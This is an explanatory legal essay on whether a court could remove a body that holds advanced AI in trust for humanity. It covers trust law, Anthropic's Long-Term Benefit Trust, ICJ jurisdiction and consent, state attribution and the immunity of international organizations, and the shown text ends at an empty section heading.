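# Whether any court could remove a trustee that holds advanced AI for all of humanity

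## Trustees, beneficiaries and what removal by a court means

In a trust, one party (the trustee) holds property or power for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries), and a court can enforce the trustee's duties to them. English judges developed the idea over several centuries, mostly for family land and money, and lawyers now also use it for pension funds and charities. Some AI companies and policy researchers have applied the idea, or something close to it, to advanced AI. Under this arrangement, one body would control the most capable systems and would have to run them for the benefit of everyone on Earth.

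A court can remove an ordinary trustee who abuses the position and appoint a replacement. It is much less clear that any court could do this to a body that holds AI for all of humanity. Part of the difficulty comes from trust law and part from rules outside it, such as those that limit lawsuits against foreign governments.

### How a trust works

Suppose a man leaves a house and $500,000 to his sister Ann, to hold for his two young children until both turn 25. Ann becomes the legal owner. Her name goes on the deed and the bank account, and she can sell the house if she thinks that wise. But she may use the property only for the children, which makes her a trustee rather than an heir.

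Ann's duties are fairly standard across the countries whose law descends from England's. She must act solely in the children's interests, so she may not, for instance, lend the savings to her own shop. She must manage the money with reasonable care. She must also be impartial between the two children unless her brother's will says otherwise, follow the will's other terms, keep accounts, and show them to the beneficiaries. Impartiality looks like the hardest of these duties to carry over to AI, because a trustee for humanity would have to be fair to some eight billion people, many of whom want opposite things from it.

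A second problem is that a private trust ordinarily needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, so that someone can hold the trustee to account, and "everyone" does not fit that rule well. Two kinds of trust avoid this requirement. A charitable trust serves a public purpose, such as relieving poverty, and a public official (in US states, usually the attorney general) enforces it on the public's behalf. A noncharitable purpose trust has a stated purpose but no beneficiaries. Delaware and some other places allow such trusts by statute, and the trust document can name the people who may enforce the trust.

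### How a court removes a trustee

Removal means ending a trustee's authority against its will and giving that authority to a successor. Suppose Ann lends $200,000 to her shop, and the shop fails.

Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most US states have adopted, the person who set up the trust, a co-trustee or a beneficiary may ask a court to remove a trustee, and a judge may also act without a request. The older child, now 19, can therefore go to court, but a neighbor who knows about the loan cannot. The daughter must then prove that Ann committed a serious breach of duty or is unfit for the post. (How a judge would apply such tests to a body that runs AI is a hard question in itself.) If the daughter succeeds, the judge will end Ann's authority and appoint a successor, perhaps a bank, which takes over the deed and the account. The judge may also order Ann to repay the money,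 but that is a separate remedy, and she could still lose the post after repaying all of it.

Removal works in Ann's case largely because of facts that nobody involved would bother to mention. Ann lives in the court's territory, the judge has no stake in whether she or her niece wins, and the land registry will change the deed and the bank will release the money even if Ann disagrees with the ruling. None of this is safe to assume about a trustee that controls AI.

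Someone in charge can also be removed without a court. A trust document can let a named person dismiss the trustee, shareholders can vote out directors, and an appointing body can decline to renew a term. These methods usually require no proof of wrongdoing, but a judge needs such proof and must hear the trustee's side and give reasons under a legal standard. Votes and appointments are limited to insiders, while a court will also hear an outsider who has a legal right to sue.

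The best-known removal in the AI industry was carried out by insiders, without a judge. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Altman was a chief executive, not a trustee, but the episode is relevant because the board had the formal power to dismiss him and could not make the dismissal last.

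### Who claims to hold AI for humanity

OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity, sounds like a trustee's duty, but OpenAI is not legally a trust. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Their directors must weigh those interests against each other, whereas Ann may not weigh her own interests against the children's. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's arrangements give the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Litigation over OpenAI's mission has already raised the question of who may sue to enforce such a promise.

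Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has added a trust in the strict legal sense, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped to draft the design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a Delaware purpose trust, so unlike Ann's trust it has no set of beneficiaries. Its five voting trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines profit with its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Another trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has narrow administrative powers meant to ensure that Delaware has jurisdiction and Delaware law applies.

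So this field has at least one real trust with a home court, but the public may not be able to use that court. The trust agreement authorizes enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for the public. A teacher in Nairobi who thinks the trustees have forgotten about humanity seems to be in the same position as Ann's neighbor.

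The Trust holds a single share of stock, not the AI itself. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, that share generally lets the Trust elect and remove a group of directors who make up a majority of the board. It carries no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the Trust elects four of seven directors. A general shareholder vote elects the other three, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of that vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If a Delaware judge removed every trustee, different people would choose the four directors, but Claude would stay with the same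 company.

In practice the trustees answer mostly to each other. They serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal, and they fill vacancies by majority vote after notifying a committee of the company's board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the Trust's share has no expiration date and that four of the five seats were filled in October, one of them by former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

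Insiders can still change the arrangement. Morley and colleagues listed three ways to amend it as of 2023. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a board majority, with the directors. As a failsafe against the trustees, a supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without their consent, and the size of the required supermajority was to grow over time.

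Accounts from October 2026 fit this picture. They describe safeguards that people inside the company operate, though they differ on where the power over the Trust lies. Early that month loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the corporate charter then in force that let other shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that any way of dismantling it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Three weeks later Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the new filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The filing also covers the possibility that the Trust's share passes to someone the mission does not bind. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

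Proposals for an international AI project would put a treaty organization in charge. For example, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", whose stated aim is to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity". Such an organization would get its duties from its founding treaty, and no trust court would supervise it unless the treaty created one.

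Of these, only Anthropic's is legally a trust, and it covers the power to pick directors. The others resemble trusts because a charter or mission commits the holder of AI to serve people outside it. The word "trustee" is still useful in a wider sense, for any body that holds AI under a charter that binds it to act for others. In that sense, the beneficiaries are all human beings.

### A hypothetical removal case

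No court has yet had to decide whether to remove a trustee that holds advanced AI for all of humanity, so an invented case is useful for testing the rules.

A trustee based in State A controls the most capable AI in the world. Its charter obliges it to run that AI for the benefit of all humanity, and for some years it does. Then it starts giving firms in State A its newest models a year before anyone else, sets prices that foreign hospitals cannot pay, and passes the proceeds to its owners. A group of people in State B say that the trustee now serves those owners. They ask a court to transfer control of the models and the data centers that run them from the trustee to a successor. The trustee denies any breach, arguing that releasing models at home first is safer because it can watch one market closely, and that the income pays for research that benefits everyone.

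The case comes in three versions, and the law treats them very differently.

- In the company version, the trustee is a private corporation under State A's law. Its owners are shareholders, and State A's government regards it as vital to the country's economic and military strength.
- In the state-body version, the trustee is an agency of State A's government, and the proceeds go to the treasury.
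- In the international version, the trustee is an organization that State A and other countries created by treaty. Its headquarters are in State A, which also has the most votes. State B may or may not have joined, and some of the answers depend on which.

In each version, the charter binds the body that controls the AI. This makes the example simpler than Anthropic's structure, and it means the claimants are asking the court for much more than the replacement of a few trustees who choose directors.

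### What a court would have to answer

The claimants win only if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Jurisdiction: does the court have the legal power to decide a case against this particular trustee?
2. Standing: does the law entitle these claimants to bring this claim?
3. Impartiality: can the judges decide between the trustee and foreign claimants without favoring their own country's side?
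4. Justiciability: can a court settle by legal standards whether the trustee has failed humanity, or is that a political choice?
5. Effect: would an order actually move control of the AI to a successor?

Ann's niece can take a yes to all five questions for granted. The people in State B face a harder problem, because a court that does well on one question tends to do badly on another. State A's courts have the most obvious power over a company based there, but their judges belong to the country that gains most if the company stays in charge. A court with judges from many countries would look more neutral to people in State B. But the most prominent court of that kind, the International Court of Justice in The Hague, gives binding judgments only in disputes between states that have consented to its jurisdiction.

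## Why the International Court of Justice needs a state's consent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the main court of the United Nations. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its 15 judges for nine-year terms, and there is no appeal against its judgments. Only states can be parties there, so State B's government would have to bring the case for its people. (The Court also gives advisory opinions to UN bodies. These need no state's consent, but they bind nobody.)

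All UN members are automatically parties to the Court's Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (Switzerland et al., 2014) distinguishes access to the Court, which comes with UN membership, from jurisdiction, which exists only if both states have agreed that the Court may settle their dispute. A UN member can therefore vote for the Court's judges without having agreed to let them settle any of its disputes.

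### Four ways to consent

Article 36 of the Statute provides for three forms of consent, and the Court's practice and rules allow a fourth.

1. Special agreement. Two states that already have a dispute agree to put it before the Court. The United States and Canada did this in 1981 over a maritime boundary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025).
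2. Treaty clause. Some treaties contain a clause that lets any party take disputes about that treaty to the Court. Article IX of the Genocide Convention is the clause that states have fought over most in recent years.
3. Optional declaration. A state announces that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made the same promise. It can then sue those states, and must appear if one of them sues it.
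4. Consent after filing. A state files a case against one that has not consented and invites it to accept. The ICJ's own handbook dates the first use of the present rule to April 11, 2003, when France agreed to a case that the Republic of the Congo had filed the previous December.

State A could consent by special agreement or after State B files the case, but either way it would already know that State B wants to take the AI away from State A's agency. It might still consent if it were sure of winning. Otherwise State B has to find consent that State A gave earlier, in a declaration or a treaty.

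### Declarations and their exceptions

Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, counted 75 states with optional declarations accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction after Iceland filed one on February 26, 2026. These states are about two in five UN members, and they don't include most of the countries where a trustee of advanced AI is likely to be based.

Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* marks those of France and the United States as ended and has no entry for Russia or China. Russia never made one, and neither did the Soviet Union. China's Nationalist government accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, but the People's Republic disowned that declaration in 1972. France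 left in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States accepted in 1946 and withdrew in 1985, after the Court had decided that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for armed rebels. (The United States did not comply with the judgment that followed.)

Two of these governments withdrew their general consent to the Court's jurisdiction when other states used the Court to challenge something those governments considered vital to their security. A government that sees its AI agency as vital to its security would probably do the same.

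A state might have time to withdraw its consent before it is sued. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case in 1984, the United States tried to exclude disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction had promised six months' notice of any termination, and the Court held it to that promise. Some declarations contain no such promise. Botswana, for example, may change or withdraw its exceptions from the moment it notifies the UN. Canada's 2023 declaration gives Canada the same freedom and also requires other states to give it six months' written notice before they sue. Canada could use those months to exclude the dispute described in the notice. Penny (2026) argues in *Compulsory in Name Only* that Canada's exceptions together amount to an effective withdrawal. Once a state has filed a valid case, though, the other side can no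 longer end it by withdrawing consent.

States use these exceptions, called reservations, to keep whole subjects away from the Court. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice* reproduces several. Poland excludes disputes about environmental protection, and Iran accepts only disputes about the immunity of states and their property. The closest precedent for AI is probably the reservation the United Kingdom made in 2017, a few months after the Court dismissed a case by the Marshall Islands over nuclear disarmament. It excludes disputes related to nuclear weapons unless the other recognized nuclear powers also consent and take part. A state with the world's best AI could make the same kind of reservation for AI.

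A state's reservations can also be used against it. Under the principle of reciprocity, the Court can hear only disputes that both states' declarations cover, so a state that is sued may rely on the claimant's reservations as well as its own. In 1957, the Court decided a case that France had brought against Norway over unpaid loans. France's declaration excluded matters that France itself considered domestic. Norway invoked that reservation, arguing that the loans were a domestic matter, and the Court ruled that it could not hear the case.

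Suppose State A accepts the Court's jurisdiction over all legal disputes except those about its national security, and State B accepts it only over legal disputes about events after January 1, 2030. State B then sues over three things the AI agency has done.

| What the agency did | Within State A's declaration? | Within State B's declaration? | Can the Court decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave home firms new models a year early, in 2029 | Yes | No, before 2030 | No |
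| Raised prices for foreign hospitals, in 2031 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gave State A's army a model that nobody else could use, in 2031 | No, national security | Yes | No |

The Court cannot hear State B's complaint about 2029 because of the cut-off date in State B's own declaration, even though State A's declaration has no date. State A would presumably then argue that hospital prices are a security matter too. The judges would decide that question, since Article 36(6) leaves disputes about jurisdiction to the Court.

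### Whether a trust for humanity is too important for consent to matter

There is a serious argument that a trustee's home state should have no say in whether a court hears the case. A consent rule makes sense when two states disagree about a border, because each is risking its own territory, but State A's agency is holding something for everyone else. Ann's niece can sue her without her consent, and it seems perverse to require State A's. Some rules of international law, known as peremptory norms, also bind every state whether or not it agrees. The standard example is the ban on genocide. A state bound by such a rule arguably should not be able to opt out of the court that applies it.

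The ICJ has rejected this reasoning even when the rule in question was about as important as a rule can be.

In East Timor (1995), Portugal sued Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia to share the oil off East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded. Portugal argued that the treaty violated the East Timorese people's right to self-determination. The judges agreed that every state owes respect for this right to the whole world (an obligation erga omnes, a category that matters mainly for who may sue). But they held that the character of a norm and the rule of consent to jurisdiction are "two different things", and they voted 14 to 2 not to decide the case. Although Australia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, Indonesia had not, and the Court could not judge Australia without first judging Indonesia.

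Armed Activities (Congo v. Rwanda, 2006) involved an even stronger norm, the ban on genocide. The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda of genocide, among other crimes. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation to Article IX, the clause that sends disputes to the Court. Congo argued that no reservation could obstruct a peremptory norm. The Court agreed that the ban is peremptory but held that this alone could not give it jurisdiction. It reasoned that the reservation left Rwanda's duty not to commit genocide intact and removed only one way of enforcing it.

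In the most recent and shortest of these cases, Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates in March 2025 of complicity in genocide in Darfur through its support for a rebel militia. The Emirates had joined the convention with the same reservation as Rwanda, and Sudan had no other basis for jurisdiction. Two months later, the Court refused to order emergency measures and voted 9 to 7 to strike the case from its list.

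A sizable minority of seven judges voted against ending Sudan's case so early, and in 2006 five judges wrote that a reservation to Article IX might conflict with the purpose of the Genocide Convention, so the law on this point could still change. But a change would help only against a state that had joined a treaty with a court clause and tried to exempt itself from the clause, not against a state that had never accepted one.

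The argument is also weaker for AI than it was for Congo or Sudan. Every state accepts that genocide is illegal, while no court has recognized a duty to run advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, let alone a peremptory one. The argument does support amending the Statute. Two-thirds of UN members would have to ratify the amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the United States and China could each block it.

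### Suing a state that helps the trustee

If State A has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, State B might sue a state that has, such as State C. Suppose State C lets its companies sell chips to State A's agency. State B could claim that State C is helping the agency betray humanity.

The obstacle is the Monetary Gold rule, named after a 1954 case. In 1943, German forces in Rome took gold that belonged to Albania's national bank. After the war, Britain wanted the gold as payment for damages that Albania owed it. Italy also wanted it, because Albania had confiscated the bank, in which Italy held most of the shares. The Court could not settle these claims without first deciding whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania was not a party to the case. The Court declined to rule because Albania's legal interests would "form the very subject-matter of the decision", according to the judgment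 as quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog.

An absent state's interest in the outcome does not by itself stop a case. In 1992 the Court let Nauru sue Australia over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared in governing the island, because it could assess Australia's conduct without first finding the other two responsible. A treaty can also remove the obstacle in advance. In 2023 the Court rejected Venezuela's objection that Britain was absent from Guyana's border case, because Britain had signed a treaty that left the dispute for Guyana and Venezuela to settle. According to a post on Verfassungsblog (2024), the Court has kept the rule despite criticism from scholars, but has applied it with varying strictness.

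State B's claim against State C looks more like the gold case than like Nauru's. State C can be responsible for helping only if State A's agency did something wrong, so the judges would have to examine State A's conduct first.

A pending case will show how far the consent requirement extends. Nicaragua sued Germany on March 1, 2024, alleging that German arms exports and other support for Israel break Germany's own duties under the Genocide Convention, the Geneva Conventions and other rules. For jurisdiction, Nicaragua relies on both states' optional declarations accepting the Court's authority and on Article IX of the Genocide Convention. The Court refused to order emergency measures that April, but also refused to drop the case. Germany then filed preliminary objections, which the judges heard from September 7 to 10, 2026.

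Germany's objections involve almost every part of the law of consent. According to JURIST's *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel* (2026), Germany argued that no "dispute" existed when Nicaragua filed, because Germany had not had a chance to respond to the complaint. It also argued that Nicaragua's claims concern situations that predate Germany's acceptance of jurisdiction, which covers only facts after April 30, 2008. It objected to the claims of racial discrimination, which fall under a separate treaty. Finally, it invoked Monetary Gold, arguing that the judges cannot decide whether Germany assisted violations by Israel, or failed to prevent them, without deciding whether Israel committed them.

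Nicaragua's agent replied the next day. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he called the events before 2008 background and said that each later German act stands on its own. On Monetary Gold, he said that Nicaragua wanted a judgment against Germany alone, which would not affect Israel's legal position, and that Israel could ask to join the case. That argument may understate the difficulty. A state can break a duty to prevent genocide by ignoring a serious risk of it, and the Court might be able to find such a risk without ruling on Israel's guilt. But complicity is much harder to separate from the conduct of the state that receives the help.

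The Court has not ruled yet. *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), by the advocacy group Law for Palestine, presumes a decision before February 2027, while Talmon (2025), in *Nicaragua v. Germany*, expected one in the first half of the year.

A win for Nicaragua on Monetary Gold would make State B's claim against State C more plausible. This could matter in practice because the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines that advanced chip factories need, both have declarations in force. The judgment would still bind only State B and State C. An order to stop supplying the agency would put pressure on it, perhaps a lot, but the agency would keep its models and authority.

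### Which treaty could carry the case

Even if State A consented to the Court's jurisdiction, State B would have to show that State A had breached an international duty, and no treaty now in force obliges a state to hold advanced AI in trust for humanity. The charter that State A's parliament wrote for its own agency would not be enough, because it is domestic law and the ICJ applies international law. State A's own promises might create an international duty. In 1974 the Court held that France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere were legally binding. If State A's president told the world that the agency would serve all of humanity, State B could argue that this promise was also binding. But the promise would have to be specific. In Congo v. Rwanda, the Court found a Rwandan minister's promise to withdraw reservations too general to bind the country.

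A treaty could supply both the duty and the consent, but the existing treaties were written for other purposes. The Genocide Convention does not cover hospital prices. The convention against racial discrimination has a clause that lets states take disputes to the Court. The agency treats foreigners worse than State A's own people, but the Court held in Qatar v. United Arab Emirates (2021) that the convention's ban on discrimination by national origin does not cover differences based on current nationality.

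Old commercial treaties come closer. The United States has "friendship, commerce and navigation" treaties with Italy, Japan and others, in which each side promises fair treatment to the other's companies and agrees that disputes may go to the ICJ. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of the Court's cases involving the United States have rested on treaty clauses. If State B had such a treaty, it could complain that the agency discriminates against its firms. State A would probably invoke the exception for essential security interests that these treaties often contain. If State B won, it could hope for equal access or compensation, but taking the models away from the agency would go far beyond what a commercial treaty promises.

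The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, is the one international treaty about AI as such, and states outside Europe may also join it. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the convention must negotiate or settle the matter by some other peaceful means that they both choose. The article lists the regular meeting of all the member states as one option but does not mention the ICJ or any other court. Two states could choose the ICJ under this clause, but both would have to agree, which amounts to a special agreement.

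The rest of the convention would give State B little to sue over anyway. It requires states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not to share AI's benefits with the world. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defense at all. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed only one, by the European Union.

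### The United States or China as State A

If the trustee is a US government agency, State B cannot use an optional declaration, because the United States has had none since the 1980s. The United States joined the Genocide Convention and the convention against racial discrimination on the condition that no state can take it to the ICJ under either treaty without its specific consent in each case. It has signed but not ratified the AI convention. A commercial treaty might let State B bring a narrower complaint about the treatment of its companies, if the treaty lasted long enough. In 2018 the Court issued an interim order against the United States under its 1955 treaty with Iran, and the United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

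If China is the home state, State B has even fewer ways to bring a case. China has no declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, has rejected the court clauses of the Genocide Convention and the racial discrimination convention, and does not appear among the signatories of the AI convention. It also seems to have no commercial treaties like the American ones that would send a dispute with State B to the Court. State B could still file a case and invite China to accept it, as the Republic of the Congo did with France, but the Court would not enter the case in its list until China agreed.

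## Which kinds of trustee can be sued

A state's consent matters only if a state is the defendant. In the company version of the running example, State B could not sue the company at the ICJ, because Article 34 of the Court's Statute provides that "Only States may be parties in cases before the Court." The judges would have to reject the case even if the company had promised in its charter to obey the Court.

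### A company before the international courts

Private individuals cannot bring cases to the ICJ either. The Court's staff receive applications from them almost every day and send back a standard refusal (Suedi 2025, *Standing*). A state may take up its own citizen's complaint against another state (ICJ, *The Court at a glance*), but the defendant must still be a state.

Ten jurists drafted the rule in 1920 for the ICJ's predecessor. Two of them wanted to let individuals bring cases. One, the French law professor Albert de Lapradelle, worried about people who had a contract with a state but no way to get justice against it. The British judge Lord Phillimore replied that no state would ever let a private individual sue it. The other eight prevailed, and the rule has hardly changed since.

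Critics have long called the rule that only states can be parties to ICJ cases outdated. Hersch Lauterpacht and Rosalyn Higgins, who both served as judges at the ICJ, considered amending it, and another judge, Robert Jennings, observed in 1995 that much of international law now directly affects individuals and corporations. Suedi accepts that individuals' place in international law would justify giving them access, but thinks an amendment impractical. It would need the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, and states have shown little enthusiasm for letting individuals sue them in other international courts. Of 30 states that had joined the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, only eight had agreed to let individuals sue them there.

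This debate is mostly about people who want to sue states. With an AI trustee, a state would want to sue a company, and Phillimore's objection is weaker there because no government would be the defendant. State A would probably still object to judges in The Hague giving orders to its national AI champion, but states have accepted something similar for the deep seabed, where a special chamber can hear cases against mining companies.

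The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, not companies. Its prosecutor could charge the company's chief executive with a war crime, for example, but not with overcharging hospitals. Even if the executive were convicted and imprisoned, the company would still control the AI.

That leaves national courts. State A's courts have power over a company based there, though people in State B may doubt that those courts would be fair. State B's courts can often hear claims about the company's business there, but the company's directors and data centers are outside State B.

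### When a company's acts count as the state's

State B could try to get around Article 34 by suing State A over what the company did. It would still need State A's consent, and it would also have to show that the company's conduct legally counts as State A's own. Lawyers call this attribution. They usually take the rules on it from a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily.

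A state does not normally answer for private companies. Article 5 makes an exception when a company exercises governmental authority that the law has given it. If a railway company has police powers, for example, its arrests count as acts of the state but its ticket sales do not. Similarly, if State A's parliament let the AI company decide which foreign buyers may have an export license, State A's acts would include those decisions but not the prices the company charges hospitals.

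One of the Commission's examples, a 1985 case before the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, involved a body a little like a trust, an Iranian foundation that held property for charitable purposes. The state had established the foundation and controlled it closely, and it could identify property for seizure. The tribunal treated it as a public body. If State A set up an AI trust with similar powers, calling it independent might not keep State A out of the case.

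Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The standard for control is high. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the contra rebels, but not for everything the rebels did. Money, weapons and general influence were not enough, and Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the rebels broke the law. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", for organized armed groups. The Commission pointed out that this tribunal was dealing with the criminal responsibility of individuals, not states, and the ICJ kept its own test in a 2007 judgment.

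Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. When a state-owned Iranian oil company took over foreign property, the claims tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its shares to direct the company to seize it. Claimants succeeded in other cases where they had evidence that the state had used its control to get a particular result. State B would therefore need evidence such as a minister's order to the company to serve home firms first. Early release to those firms would then be State A's act, but State A would still not be responsible for prices that the company chose by itself.

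Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for a private act by later adopting it as its own. In 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran was already at fault for failing to protect the embassy, but the ICJ held that the occupation itself became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini announced that it would continue and other authorities carried out that policy. Approval alone is usually not enough, so State A's president could praise the AI company for looking after its own country without making State A responsible. A decree that made early release to home firms national policy probably would make State A responsible.

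### When a state fails to regulate

State B does not have to attribute the company's conduct to State A if State A had its own duty to regulate the company. The International Court of Justice explained this in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, after some governments argued that they were not responsible for private companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The Court said states must use due diligence in regulating those companies, which means making serious efforts to prevent the harm. A state that fails to limit private emissions may be responsible for its own failure.

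State B would then not need to find a minister's order, and it would have to prove damage only if it wanted compensation. The ICJ said that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if the act causes no harm, but compensation requires a sufficiently direct and certain link between the act and the damage.

State B would have difficulty identifying a legal duty that State A had breached. In the climate opinion, the Court could point to climate treaties and to a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders. No treaty requires State A to make an AI company serve humanity. An older rule might help in some cases. In 1949 the Court held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. That rule could apply if State A knew that the company's AI was breaking into State B's hospital computers and did nothing, but it is much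 harder to apply if the company charges those hospitals too much.

International law may come to impose more duties on companies directly. Völkerrechtsblog's *The private life of the ICJ advisory opinion on climate change* notes that duties in international law still fall mainly on states, but that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has found that corporations have climate obligations too. Such a duty would not by itself give State B a court where it could sue the company. The Inter-American Court, like the ICJ, decides cases only against states.

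Suppose State B overcomes all of this and wins. According to the climate opinion, a state breaching its obligations may have to revoke wrongful laws and administrative measures, and a court could order a state with an inadequate climate plan to adopt a proper one. A court could perhaps order State A to repeal a law that gave the company exclusive control of advanced AI, or to pass rules that made the company honor its charter.

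Repealing the law would come fairly close to removal. But the ICJ's judgment would bind State A, not the company, whose directors would keep their authority until State A's parliament, regulators or courts acted. State A might also comply in a milder way, such as by capping prices. Unlike the judge in Ann's case, who could end her authority and name a bank to replace her, the ICJ could not remove the company or name its replacement.

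### International organizations

A treaty organization cannot be a party to a case before the ICJ, because Article 34 excludes organizations as well as companies. The ICJ can still ask an organization for information, and it notifies the organization when a case concerns the organization's founding treaty.

State B could sue State A over its conduct inside the organization if State A had consented to the Court's jurisdiction. In a similar case in 2011, the Court held that Greece had broken an agreement with its neighbor, now called North Macedonia, by objecting to that country's admission to NATO. The Court ruled on Greece's conduct but not on NATO's. It could likewise rule that State A had voted wrongly on hospital prices, but the organization would still be running the AI.

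In national courts, the obstacle is usually immunity. Organizations shared by many states have it because any one state could interfere with their work if its judges could give them orders. This is a good reason in the AI case. If the trustee had its headquarters in State A and no immunity, a State A judge might hand the models to a State A company. But the same immunity also stops people in State B from suing.

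Many lawyers have argued that an organization should have immunity only if people with complaints against it can pursue them elsewhere. Their main support is the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two men who worked at the European Space Agency's site in Darmstadt claimed that they were legally its employees, and German courts dismissed the claim because the agency was immune. The European Court found no violation of the men's right of access to a court. It said that a "material factor" was whether they had a reasonable alternative, and found that they did, including the agency's own appeals board.

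This left open what would happen to people with no alternative. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area. A small force of Dutch peacekeepers had failed to protect it. Relatives sued the Netherlands and the UN in Dutch courts. In 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the UN's immunity was absolute, and the relatives took their complaint to the European Court of Human Rights.

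The relatives also lost at the European Court of Human Rights, in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013). They argued that immunity could not cover a claim based on genocide, but the judges held that even so grave an accusation does not override immunity in a civil case. The relatives also argued that they had nowhere else to bring their claim, and the court agreed that this was "beyond doubt". A 1993 agreement with Bosnia required a claims commission, but apparently nobody had set one up. Even so, the judges held that the lack of an alternative did not automatically make immunity unlawful, and that the UN's failure to provide one was not the Netherlands' fault.

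Papa, an international lawyer in Rome, argues that the judges in the Srebrenica case should have presumed that the UN's immunity was consistent with human rights when they interpreted it. They could then have made immunity conditional on the claimants having another remedy. That seems fairer, since the decision let an organization benefit from its own failure to create a remedy. But the court stressed that the case involved military operations under the Security Council's powers to keep the peace. A complaint about the price of hospital software doesn't involve such operations, so a European court might give more weight to the lack of another remedy.

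The relatives had more success against a member state. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10% of the losses suffered by the families of about 350 men who had taken refuge in the Dutch peacekeepers' compound. People in State B might likewise win compensation from a member of the AI organization, but that would not change who controls the AI.

American law gives many organizations less protection. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, helped finance a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. People living nearby sued it in Washington, where it is based. They said the plant had damaged their health and livelihoods, and that the IFC had paid out the money without making sure the plant met the loan's environmental conditions. Lower courts dismissed the case because they considered the IFC's immunity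 almost absolute.

A 1945 U.S. statute gives international organizations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity then, but people can now sue them over some kinds of commercial activity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the same limit applies to organizations such as the IFC.

The villagers later lost anyway, in the D.C. Circuit's *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). The court held that the core of their complaint was the operation of a plant in India, while the commercial exception requires a connection to the United States. Decisions made in Washington about the loan were not enough.

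People in State B might have a better chance in court if the AI organization had its headquarters in the United States. The IFC had financed someone else's power plant, but the AI organization would set prices and release dates itself, possibly in Washington. Its lawyers would point out that the patients were in State B, and it is hard to guess which argument would win. The organization's founders could settle the matter in advance by waiving its immunity in the founding treaty, or by copying the UN's rule, which protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it expressly agrees otherwise.

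### Opinions that a treaty makes decisive

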